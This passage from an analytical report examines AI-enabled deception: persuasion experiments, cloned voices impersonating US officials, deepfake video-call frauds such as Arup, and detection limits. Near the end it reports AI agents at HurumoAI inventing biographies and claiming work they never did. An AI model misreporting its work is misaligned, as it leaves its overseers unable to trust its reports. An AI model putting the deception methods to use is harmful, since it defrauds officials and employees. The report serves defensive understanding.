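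After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, since people reinterpret oddities once they know that something was wrong. But the participants couldn't have picked the right partner so reliably unless the oddities were already there. They apparently had enough clues but no reason to use them, which suggests that someone already suspicious would do considerably better than they did before the reveal. That person wouldn't do as well as 20 out of 22, however, with only one correspondent to judge and no human partner for comparison.

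### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations in all, that compared how well AI models and people persuade strangers. The researchers recruited 6,923 people through an online research platform and matched them with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. In three of the four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

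| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

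The lead vanished when the researchers made the AI write like a debater, sending about 50 words per message after a delay of about a minute and a half instead of almost 300 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won mostly by making more factual claims. The claims didn't have to be true, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

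Much of that advantage would probably disappear over email. Someone writing to a single target can spend an hour on 300 words, and nobody expects an instant reply. But the slowed-down AI still tied with coached debaters, and people rated it as more humanlike than the fast version. Speed matters again when a front writes to many people, because an operator with a hundred targets can't spend an hour on each message.

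The fourth study measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the share of the bonus donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. But the charity was real and well known, so participants didn't have to decide whether it existed, which is the first thing a front has to get people to believe.

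The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A front that needs someone's cooperation for a year would have to keep writing, and the experiment didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

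### Volunteers and wary professionals

All of these participants had agreed to talk to a stranger, and those in the WhatsApp study had to keep talking for a week. The experiment therefore skipped the stage at which most people would ignore the message, which is also where VAGue Focus seems to have done badly. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note of their own results that a very persuasive AI may still be unable to reach the people it is supposed to persuade.

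The participants could also check very little, and the WhatsApp study allowed no calls, video or links. A government analyst can look up the firm, ask a colleague or report the message to a security office, and he may have heard warnings about exactly this kind of offer. He could also lose his clearance or career, while the participants risked an unwanted app or part of a £1 bonus. Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants were probably more digitally literate than the usual victims, so real targets might be easier to deceive. That is plausible for romance scams, but it doesn't obviously apply to officials.

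Still, the few officials who answer have chosen to talk to a stranger for money, much as the volunteers did. An official who has just lost his job may be less wary than his training would suggest. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide to people who have already replied than to everyone who gets the email.

These experiments are also better evidence about the first request than about later ones. Installing an app for a friendly stranger is a bit like writing a harmless article for $300, in that neither requires much or gives an obvious reason to refuse. An AI correspondent could plausibly get a fair number of willing people that far. None of the experiments tested whether it could then get a professional to send something confidential. The operators behind Nimbus apparently didn't expect email to be enough, since they tried in every draft to get the recipient onto a call.

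## Cloned voices and the impersonation of US officials

Hearing someone speak used to be a good way to check a suspicious message, especially if the voice was familiar, but AI has made this less reliable. In 2025, people used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials when contacting governors, members of Congress and foreign ministers. Because the officials were real, these cases are only indirect evidence about invented organizations, but they show how cloned voices are used against people with good reason to be careful.

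### How software imitates a voice

Engineers could make one recorded voice sound like another long before modern AI. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) dates the first such techniques to about 65 years before deepfakes. By 2023, software could also imitate a speaker who wasn't in its training data, using a few seconds to a few minutes of audio.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines how voice cloning works. One neural network, the encoder, reduces a recording to a compact description of the speaker's voice. A second, the decoder, produces new speech that fits the description. The decoder can start from written text or from a recording of somebody else, keeping the words and changing the voice.

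A recorded message is easier to fake than a live conversation because its maker can discard bad attempts and the listener can't ask questions. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a 40-second call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) write in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that the audio cost the political consultant behind it $150. He later received a $6 million fine.

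A live conversation is harder. If a person talks and software changes his voice, he can answer at once, but he has to know what the imitated person would know. If an AI model does the talking, it must interpret each remark and reply without an odd pause, and handle interruptions and unexpected questions. The FBI lists a lag on voice calls as a warning sign, though a bad connection can also cause one.

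### The campaign against US officials

On May 15, 2025, the FBI warned that since April, impersonators had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials or their contacts. A second FBI notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 19, 2025), moved the start of the activity back to 2023 and added impersonations of members of Congress and messages to officials' relatives.

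The impersonator usually begins with a text message about something the target knows well and almost immediately asks to continue on an encrypted app, such as Signal or WhatsApp. The impersonator may then discuss trade or security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or mention that a company is considering the target for its board. Some impersonators go on to ask for a copy of a passport, a wire transfer abroad or an introduction to someone else. Others ask for a code that would give them access to the target's contact list. The list helps them choose the next target and a name that person will trust.

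The fake consultancies also flatter their targets and move them to private apps, but they spend weeks building trust before they ask for anything sensitive. Someone who impersonates a cabinet member can apparently skip much of that. The FBI's notices don't establish whether one group was responsible, and the mix of requests, from trade policy to wire transfers, would also fit several groups with different aims.

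Two weeks after the first notice, The Wall Street Journal reported that someone had been posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*, senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from a person who seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. The calls didn't come from her number. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated. Some at first took the texts for real White House requests, while others noticed that the messages didn't sound like her.

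The impostor sometimes asked for money, according to an ABC News report carried by the radio station KJLH. The Yeshiva World's *FBI Warns of AI Threat After Trump's Chief of Staff Targeted* says the impostor also asked for a list of people who might receive presidential pardons, and describes the messages as oddly formal and sometimes ungrammatical. Trump told reporters that someone had breached the phone, but it was unclear how. Commsrisk quotes the Journal's article, which reported that FBI officials had told the White House they didn't believe a foreign nation was involved.

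In mid-June 2025, someone opened a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The name resembles the secretary of state's email address but was only a label. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* describes a cable that warned all US diplomatic posts about the account. Its user had contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The user left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text inviting them to talk on Signal. According to the cable, the user probably wanted information or access to accounts.

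The cable describes recorded messages in Rubio's voice, not a conversation. Wiles's impersonator made calls, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the cloned voice could answer questions.

Neither case has a publicly known victim. Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, found no public evidence that Rubio's impersonator had fooled anyone. This is only weak evidence that the impersonator failed, because an official who had been fooled would have good reason to keep quiet. According to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, the State Department saw no direct threat to its own systems but warned that the people contacted could expose information it had shared with them.

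In December 2025, the FBI still attributed the campaign to unknown actors, as CyberScoop noted, and there seem to have been no arrests or public attributions since. The FBI's later warnings concern other schemes. A June 2026 warning describes Russian intelligence officers who phish for messaging-app accounts. A July warning describes scammers who pose as FBI staff to people who have already lost money to fraud, much as the operators of False Witness did. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) reports that these scammers now use AI-generated video of FBI officials.

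Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose from 17,300 in 2024 to 32,500 in 2025, with losses of about $800 million, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. Those figures include many ordinary phone scams, so they don't measure how often impersonators clone officials' voices.

An impersonator doesn't always need a cloned voice. Federal prosecutors alleged in 2025 that a scammer posing as Steve Witkoff, an adviser to Trump, obtained $250,000 in cryptocurrency that a supporter meant to donate toward the inauguration. MS NOW's *AI-enabled Marco Rubio impostor reportedly targets top officials* mentions this case without referring to a cloned voice.

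### Cloned executives

In July 2024, a scammer posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, failed to deceive another Ferrari executive because of a single question. The executive had received WhatsApp messages, apparently from Vigna, about a big acquisition. They came from an unfamiliar number and had a different profile picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* (2024). On the phone, the caller said he was using another number because the matter was confidential. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* reports that he had Vigna's southern Italian accent.

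The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Fortune (2024) also carried this account, which comes from unnamed people. Ferrari declined to comment.

The voice was good enough to keep the conversation going, but the caller didn't know what Vigna knew. Personal questions like this work well as long as an impostor can't find the answer written down somewhere. Someone who had stolen Vigna's messages might have known the title. People also have to be suspicious before they ask their boss to prove who he is, and the strange number and the intonation had already made the Ferrari executive suspicious.

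Employees elsewhere were apparently less suspicious. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) describes a New York indictment of three people who allegedly stole about $129 million. Prosecutors say the group emailed accounting staff, posing as their chief executive, and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In phone or video calls, the group used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes his image. They then referred the employee to a supposed attorney at a major law firm, who explained where to wire the money.

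Jacob Soall, one of the defendants, usually played the attorney, reading from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to ITPro's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, the script was meant to stop victims from discussing the matter with colleagues. Employees who knew the chief executive's voice had probably never heard the attorney's, so that role did not require a cloned voice.

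These are allegations, and the prosecutors don't separate the effect of the cloned voices from that of the emails and the script. Most attempts probably failed. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The six losses ITPro lists average about $5.3 million. If they are typical, the $129 million would represent about 24 thefts. The true number may be higher, since prosecutors tend to mention the largest losses.

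### What listeners notice

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans. In their first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median participant answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the other speaker, the median participant answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

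These medians show roughly how much recognizing a voice should reassure a listener. An impostor who sounds similar passes 11% of the time and the real person 100%, so recognizing the voice has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If the listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the caller is fake, recognizing the voice lowers it to about 3%. With a clone, the ratio is 0.83, and the probability falls only to about 17%.

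The participants had just heard the speaker for the first time, in clips that averaged about five seconds. Someone who has worked with Wiles for years would probably do better, at least with a longer message.

In the second experiment, another 300 people heard one clip at a time, knowing that some were AI-generated, and tried to tell whether each was real. They identified 60.8% of the clones but also called 32.6% of the real voices fake. A clone was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely as a real voice to be called fake. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found accuracies of 70% to 80%, but those studies used less advanced cloning.

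*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also tested artificial voices that didn't copy a particular person. It used 40 real voices, 40 clones of them, and 40 voices that software created to match a given gender, age and accent. Each voice spoke one sentence. Fifty people took part in each of three experiments, and the table shows how often they judged a voice to be human.

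| Experiment | Real voices | Clones | Invented voices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% | not tested |
| Lavan and colleagues, real and invented | 81% | not tested | 41% |
| Lavan and colleagues, real and cloned | 62% | 58% | not tested |
| Lavan and colleagues, all three kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Clones were much more convincing to Lavan's listeners than to Barrington's. One likely reason is that Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, while Barrington and colleagues used only two short answers per speaker. Lavan's group also regenerated sentences with audible flaws and removed breaths and other noises from all recordings, which may have made the real voices sound less human. A scammer could also discard flawed attempts when preparing a voicemail, but not during a live call.

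Invented voices did clearly worse than clones, perhaps surprisingly, since they didn't have to resemble anyone. Clones may have done better because they inherit a real speaker's quirks. These voices date from October 2024, though, and newer invented voices may do as well as clones.

Both studies used recordings, so neither tested responses to interruptions or unexpected questions. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 people, the median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of length and scripting. They suggest that people who doubt a caller ask open-ended questions and keep the caller talking. This is sensible advice, but the clones in the experiment only repeated answers that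 real people had given. A live AI speaker would have to make up its own answers, which could make it easier to catch, while a human with a changed voice might sound quite natural.

### A voice for an invented firm

An invented spokesperson is easier to fake than Rubio because nobody knows how the spokesperson is supposed to sound. He only has to sound human and know enough about his firm.

The low scores for invented voices are less of an obstacle than they seem. People who run a front can answer the phone themselves, as Soall allegedly did when he played the attorneys, or clone the voice of an obscure person, which the target wouldn't recognize. An AI agent with no human helper depends more on the technology, and a half-hour call gives the listener far more to notice than one sentence does. But the person called usually isn't listening for a fake. Lavan and colleagues had participants rate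 how trustworthy each voice sounded before telling them that some were synthetic, and the invented voices scored slightly higher than the real ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100).

A synthetic voice, like an AI portrait, wouldn't prove that a firm is a front, since many honest companies use one to answer customers' calls. It would be much more suspicious if a named director used one while claiming to speak in person.

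Voice cloning probably helps people who impersonate officials more than it helps people who invent firms, because a more realistic voice doesn't give an invented spokesperson the authority of a secretary of state.

The FBI advises people to call the supposed sender on a number they have found independently, but any number they find for an invented firm probably leads back to the front. RiverMerge's American number was dead, which was a useful warning, but an AI voice could have answered it, so an answered call doesn't show that a firm is real.

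Some impersonators invent an official at a real institution. In a separate campaign that began in April 2025, a hacker whom security companies linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service posed as a State Department official who didn't exist. He invited think-tank scholars, activists and former diplomats to a meeting to gain access to their Gmail accounts. He used a fake department address and official logos, according to TRT World, and knew the department's naming conventions well. His targets had no real official's voice to compare with his, but they could have called the State Department to ask whether he worked there.

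## Video meetings and the Arup fraud

A deceiver has more to fake on a video call than on the phone. The face has to move with the words, the person has to react, and there may be several people on the screen. The operators of Nimbus Hub Consulting still wanted their targets on video, probably because people tend to trust someone they have seen. In the best-known fake meeting, criminals impersonated the chief financial officer (CFO) of the engineering firm Arup in January 2024 and stole about $25.6 million. Hong Kong police described something much simpler than a live meeting of several people staged by AI, although some retellings treat the case as proof that AI can do this.

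### How the fraud unfolded

In mid-January, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the CFO in the United Kingdom. It said that the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*, citing police statements, reports that the employee at first suspected phishing, but he joined a video conference anyway.

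The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports what police told journalists about the call. The invitation was for a meeting with four to six other participants, and some of those who appeared looked like finance staff from headquarters whom the employee recognized. The supposed CFO spent most of the time giving instructions and then ended the meeting abruptly, by which time the employee had dropped his doubts.

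The impostors sent further payment instructions by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters in the UK.

Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. A spokesperson said the criminals had used fake voices and images but had not compromised any of the firm's internal systems (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*).

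The meeting was only a small part of the scheme. The employee was suspicious before it and acted on text messages after it, so the meeting apparently served mainly to overcome his suspicion. The impostors also approached other staff in Hong Kong by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video. Market Realist reports that two or three employees were approached and that they didn't give police a full account. Nobody has said publicly why only one of them is known to have paid.

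### Whether anyone on the call could answer

The most authoritative account is *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024. Police believed the criminals had made the video in advance from public clips and recordings of the CFO's voice. The reply states that because the meeting was prerecorded, "there was actually no interaction between the informant and the fraudster."

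The Standard reports that the impostors asked the employee to introduce himself briefly and gave him no other chance to take part. The two accounts are compatible, since a recording can include a request for an introduction and continue regardless of the reply.

In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, a senior inspector says the employee didn't interrupt because subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors and scammers pretend to be too busy for questions. The prerecorded video would have failed at the first unexpected question, so the criminals chose a situation where an employee was unlikely to ask one.

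ETC Journal (2025), by contrast, describes a "real-time deepfake meeting" as a sign of growing criminal sophistication. The police account deserves more weight because it comes from the investigators, who gave it in February and still held to it in June. It is not conclusive, though, because the government reply states only what police "believed", and the public accounts don't mention a recording of the call.

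It is also unclear how many of the faces were synthetic. Kong's *'Everyone looked real'* quotes Baron Chan, a senior police officer, as saying that "everyone you see is fake". But the government's reply mentions source material only for the CFO. The colleagues may have been speaking deepfakes or little more than silent footage.

The accounts also differ on less important details. The government says the first contact was an email, but *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) also mentions social media messages. The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024) calls the employee "she", while most reports say "he". Prakash writes that the company inquired a week after the first contact, whereas The Standard says the employee contacted headquarters a week after the transfers. The Standard's longer timeline fits the dates better, since police received the report on January 29, according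 to Hong Kong Free Press.

Police had arrested nobody when the case became public, and they were still investigating in June 2024. They seem to have announced no arrests since. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, from December 2024, mentions 27 arrests in a deepfake case, but that case involved a separate ring that ran dating scams.

The Arup fraud is therefore good evidence that recorded video can overcome the doubts of a finance employee, even one who knows the people shown, but not that software could hold a conversation with him. Longer calls can also use recorded video. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake CFO, who told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police again believed that the criminals had altered public videos and played them during the call.

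### Later calls

Also in 2024, scammers tried and failed to deceive an agency head at the advertising group WPP. They made a WhatsApp account with a public photo of Mark Read, the chief executive, and arranged a Microsoft Teams call. TechRadar's *Top WPP advertising executive hit by scammers using voice cloning attack* reports that they impersonated a second executive with YouTube footage and a voice clone, while the fake Read stayed off camera. With Read off camera, they had to fake only one moving face.

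A case in Singapore came closer to repeating the Arup fraud. On March 24, 2025, someone posing as a multinational's CFO contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong police force recover over $670000 in a scam* (2025), the impostor told the director to join a video conference about a restructuring and to speak to a partner at a law firm. The supposed lawyer then called to stress confidentiality. People Matters' *Beware! Global firm almost lost $500K to deepfake AI scam* says the video conference appeared to include the chief executive and other senior executives.

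The director sent more than $499,000 on March 26. The next day, the scammers asked for another $1.4 million, according to Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025). He became suspicious and alerted his bank, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and froze the money on March 28. The scammers might have kept the first payment if they hadn't asked for more. The Singapore Police Force had published a warning about this kind of fraud, *Joint advisory on scams involving digital manipulation* (2025), twelve days before the first message, but it apparently didn't help the director.

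In 2026, a person in Singapore lost at least S$4.9 million after a Zoom call with what looked like Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials. The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong* reports that before the call, the victim received a WhatsApp message and an email in the name of the secretary to the cabinet, a nondisclosure agreement to sign, and a letter with the prime minister's signature that promised repayment within 15 business days. The email address belonged to a commercial provider, not the government. The victim paid after the call and discovered the fraud only by contacting the real secretary.

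Police later obtained footage of that call. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage from Zoom video conference involving impersonation of senior government officials* (2026) points out a distorted background and a partly hidden Zoom logo that didn't line up with the person in front of it. The victim either missed these faults or explained them away, which is easy because video calls often look bad.

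North Korean groups have used fake calls to get people to install malware. In 2025, the security company Huntress described an attack on an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation. Huntress attributed it to a North Korean group called BlueNoroff. The employee joined a group call with deepfakes of the foundation's senior leaders, but the microphone didn't work. The people on the screen recommended a download to fix it. The broken microphone gave the employee a reason to install the malware and meant that nobody on the screen had to answer questions.

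Google's Mandiant described a similar attack in 2026, in which the victim reported seeing a deepfake of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive. Mandiant couldn't recover evidence to confirm that AI was involved. The video may have been a real recording, since Kaspersky, another security company, found in 2025 that BlueNoroff had shown some targets webcam recordings of earlier victims. Such recordings can look as live as a deepfake and have no synthetic face to detect.

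Criminals can steal this much without video. In April 2026, a chief executive in Singapore transferred $36.3 million after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of the parent company. The loss was larger than Arup's, although police seized $9.7 million of it. Fintech News Singapore doesn't mention a deepfake.

Nobody has a reliable count of fake video calls. In a Gartner survey cited in Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), 36% of chief information security officers reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's video call in the previous 12 months, and 41% reported one on an audio call. These figures include failed attempts and depend on firms recognizing deepfakes correctly. Court cases may produce better evidence. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) reports that the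 United States has requested the extradition of all three defendants in the $129 million case. A trial could reveal whether the fake executives on the defendants' alleged video calls could answer questions.

### Recorded footage, live face swaps and avatars

Someone who wants to fake a person on a video call has three main techniques.

With prerecorded footage, most of the work happens before the call. The deceivers collect video of the person they are impersonating, alter it to fit a script and play it during the meeting. One person can run the call. As with a recorded voice message, the deceivers can discard bad attempts beforehand, but the footage won't change in response to what others say.

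In a live face swap, a person does the talking. The software finds the speaker's face in each video frame, estimates its expression and angle, and draws another face with the same expression over it. Because a person hears and answers the questions, the conversation doesn't have to follow a script. A deceiver imitating someone the target knows also needs to sound like that person, and the altered voice has to stay in sync with the lips.

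US prosecutors describe an apparent example from 2025. Three managers at an American subsidiary of Telekom Malaysia allegedly kept collecting the salary of an employee who had left in 2020. When they finally recorded his departure, HR staff in Malaysia wanted an exit interview, so the managers recruited someone to play him. The staff then asked for a video call. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026), the impostor used an AI program to appear with the former employee's face.

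Prosecutors don't say whether the staff believed him, but they allege that the managers were still claiming false expenses in January 2026. So the call apparently didn't expose the fraud. It was also a fairly easy test, since the staff were in another country and the man had left five years earlier. These remain allegations.

A less successful attempt took place in January 2026, when Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, interviewed a job candidate called Kenta. IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* reports that Kenta took 30 to 45 seconds to turn on his camera, used a virtual background, and had a face that looked "very soft". When Rebholz asked about his career, Kenta laughed. Moveris, a company that sells deepfake detection, estimated a 95% chance of a face swap.

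Rebholz was already suspicious before he saw the face. The person who recommended Kenta had pressed for a quick reply, and Kenta's location didn't match his résumé. An executive at another security company thought the attempt was low-effort, so it probably isn't a good guide to the best face swaps of 2026. Calls with visible faults are also more likely to become public, because somebody noticed the faults.

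Criminals can buy face-swap software. The Record reports that a UN agency found more than ten sellers offering deepfake software on Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. But criminals still need people to run the scams. Hong Kong police arrested 27 people in a dating-scam ring that took in more than HK$360 million.

The third technique is an avatar driven by a language model, with no human speaker. One program transcribes the target's speech, a language model writes a reply, another program speaks it, and a fourth animates a face to match. Each step adds delay. In ordinary conversation, people answer within a fraction of a second, and they nod or frown while the other person is still talking. An avatar that starts to react only after the speaker has finished will seem odd, even if every frame looks perfect.

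Companies sell interactive avatars for uses such as customer service, and some advertise replies in under a second. That may be fast enough for a call in which the target expects a slight lag. But the advertised speeds don't show whether an avatar would convince a suspicious listener, and none of the cases described here is known to have involved one.

| Technique | People needed during the call | Delay | Likely faults | Use in known deceptions |
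| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prerecorded footage | One to play it | None, because it doesn't answer | Ignores questions; ends abruptly | Arup and the Hong Kong trading company, according to police |
| Live face swap | One speaker per face | Slight | Blurring or distortion when the face turns or something covers it; voice out of time with the lips | Alleged at Telekom Malaysia; suspected in Kenta's interview |
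| Avatar driven by a language model | None | Added at each step | Late reactions; trouble with interruptions | None confirmed in these cases |

If a front organization has human operators, the easiest way to fake a video call is for one of them to appear with his own face and introduce himself as an employee of the nonexistent firm. He needs none of these techniques because, as on the phone, he doesn't have to resemble anyone the target knows. A face swap is useful if he wants to hide his identity or has to match a photograph on the firm's staff page, which is perhaps why someone at Nimbus asked about one.

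An AI agent without a human helper doesn't have that choice. It would need an avatar for any real conversation, and avatars have the weakest record of these techniques. It could avoid video altogether, as many honest people do, or play a recording, then leave and blame a bad connection. The fake executives at Arup got away with something similar because they outranked the person they were deceiving. An unknown consultant would have a harder time if he refused to answer a question from the official he was trying to hire.

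### Why a group is harder to fake than one person

Several synthetic people on one call have to respond to each other as well as to the target. Adding fakes quickly increases the number of pairs who might be expected to look at each other, agree, interrupt or laugh at the same joke, from one pair with a single fake and the target to 15 with five fakes.

Each extra synthetic person also adds another chance of a visible fault. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of showing a fault that the target notices, and the faults are independent. One fake would then get through the call without the target noticing a fault 90% of the time, but all five would do so only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). These numbers are illustrative, and real faults might not be independent, because a bad connection or a poor program could affect every face at once.

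Adding fake participants to a call takes different work for each technique. Live face swaps need a human speaker for each participant who might have to talk at any moment, and the speakers have to know the same story. Avatars don't need more people, but the software has to select which one answers and keep them from interrupting or contradicting each other. If the target knows all the people being impersonated, each fake also needs the right voice, manner and memories.

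Recorded footage avoids most of this, because the deceivers can plan the whole conversation in advance. It also helps them that most people in a large meeting say nothing. At Arup the CFO did most of the talking, and his colleagues mainly had to be visible. A call with six faces may therefore be technically easier to fake than a call with one face that can answer questions.

The group on the call was still persuasive. A person who sees five familiar colleagues may feel that five people have confirmed the request. But if the same criminals control everything on the screen, the other four faces add little evidence to the first, just as a staff page adds little evidence that an organization is real when the same person wrote the rest of its website.

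### How well people and software spot fake video

In experiments, people are poor at recognizing deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that average accuracy for video was about 57%, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. Most such experiments use short clips, whereas a person on a live call can ask questions.

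Security companies still publish lists of visible signs of a deepfake. In Khaleej Times' *Deepfake fraud* (2026), a Kaspersky researcher mentions light on the face that doesn't match the surroundings, a blurred hairline and unusual blinking. But video compression can also blur an honest caller's hairline.

Automated detectors did much worse on deepfakes found online than on those in earlier tests, which were mostly made by researchers, often with older methods. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had encountered online in 2024, including 45 hours of video. Its measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. On the new videos, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower than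 on earlier benchmarks, which would bring even a nearly perfect detector down to about chance. Commercial detectors and open-source ones retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

A later test, *Fit for Purpose? Deepfake Detection in the Real World* (2025), used political deepfakes that had circulated publicly and had similar results. Paid detectors did better than free ones, but all of them had trouble with this material, especially video. Detection may now be better or worse than these tests found, because general AI models improved a great deal at recognizing synthetic portraits within a few weeks in 2026, but video generators have improved too. Both tests also used published clips, not live calls.

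Even a good detector is much more useful for checking a suspicious call than for monitoring every meeting in a company. Suppose it catches 90% of fake calls and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and that one call in 1,000 is fake. Fewer than 2% of the calls it flags would be fake, and employees would soon learn to ignore the warnings. But if someone already thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular call is fake, a warning from the same detector raises that to about 82%.

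People can also test the caller directly. Hong Kong police recommend asking him to turn his head in each direction and asking a personal question, like the one that ended the call at Ferrari. Prakash suggests having him pick up a pencil, and Rebholz would ask him to remove his virtual background. Recorded footage should fail any of these tests because it can't respond to the target. A live face swap might pass the visual tests, and will probably pass more of them as the software improves, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. The personal question doesn't depend on image quality.

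All of these tests would probably have helped the employee at Arup, who knew the people he thought he was seeing. They offer much less protection against an invented firm, because its spokesman has no shared past with the target and, if he appears with his own face, can easily turn his head and pick up a pencil.

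## Running the whole organization with AI agents

A front can have a convincing website, emails and phone calls and still fail because they contradict each other. A director has to give the same biography on a call as in his emails, and he has to know what his colleagues have promised. Somebody also has to turn up for appointments. People who run a front can remember most of this, but a language model has no access to earlier conversations unless software saves a record and includes it in the model's input, which is limited in length.

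Since 2025, several open experiments have had AI agents run a business or work together for weeks or months. These experiments show how well agents keep their story consistent and how much people still have to do for them, though none was set up to build a front.

### A start-up staffed by agents

In June 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI, a company in which his two co-founders and three employees were AI agents. Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, helped him connect several software platforms so the agents could use email, Slack, text messages, phone and video. Ratliff followed the company on his podcast, Shell Game, up to the January episode *Launch* (2026), and the company was still operating that spring.

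Each agent had its own memory. For Kyle Law, the chief executive, this was a Google document that Ratliff thought had reached about 300 pages. Ratliff explains in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that the original prompt contained little more than a description of Kyle as a start-up type who was thinking about founding a company. When Ratliff phoned and asked for more, the model made up a Stanford education and jobs at two earlier start-ups. The software saved these claims in the document, which the model consulted in every later conversation, so Kyle kept repeating them.

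This simple system made an invented biography more stable, which is what a front needs. But nobody chose what the model made up, and an outsider could easily check some of it, like the Stanford degree.

In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff says the agents called him to report work they had never done, and that perhaps 10% of what they told him was invented. He also had to tell them what to do all day.

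Ratliff's agents had no sense of time. When they supervised a human intern, they would assign her work and then forget they had asked for it. The applicants for her job knew that the company's staff were AI, and a video avatar interviewed them. According to Ratliff, the intern could tell at once that she was speaking to AI agents.

An earlier test by Ratliff shows a different weakness, which is that an agent can stick to its own story and still miss an obvious oddity in someone else's. In 2024, he had two AI copies of himself talk on the phone. Each named its children, and neither remarked that the other's children had the same names.

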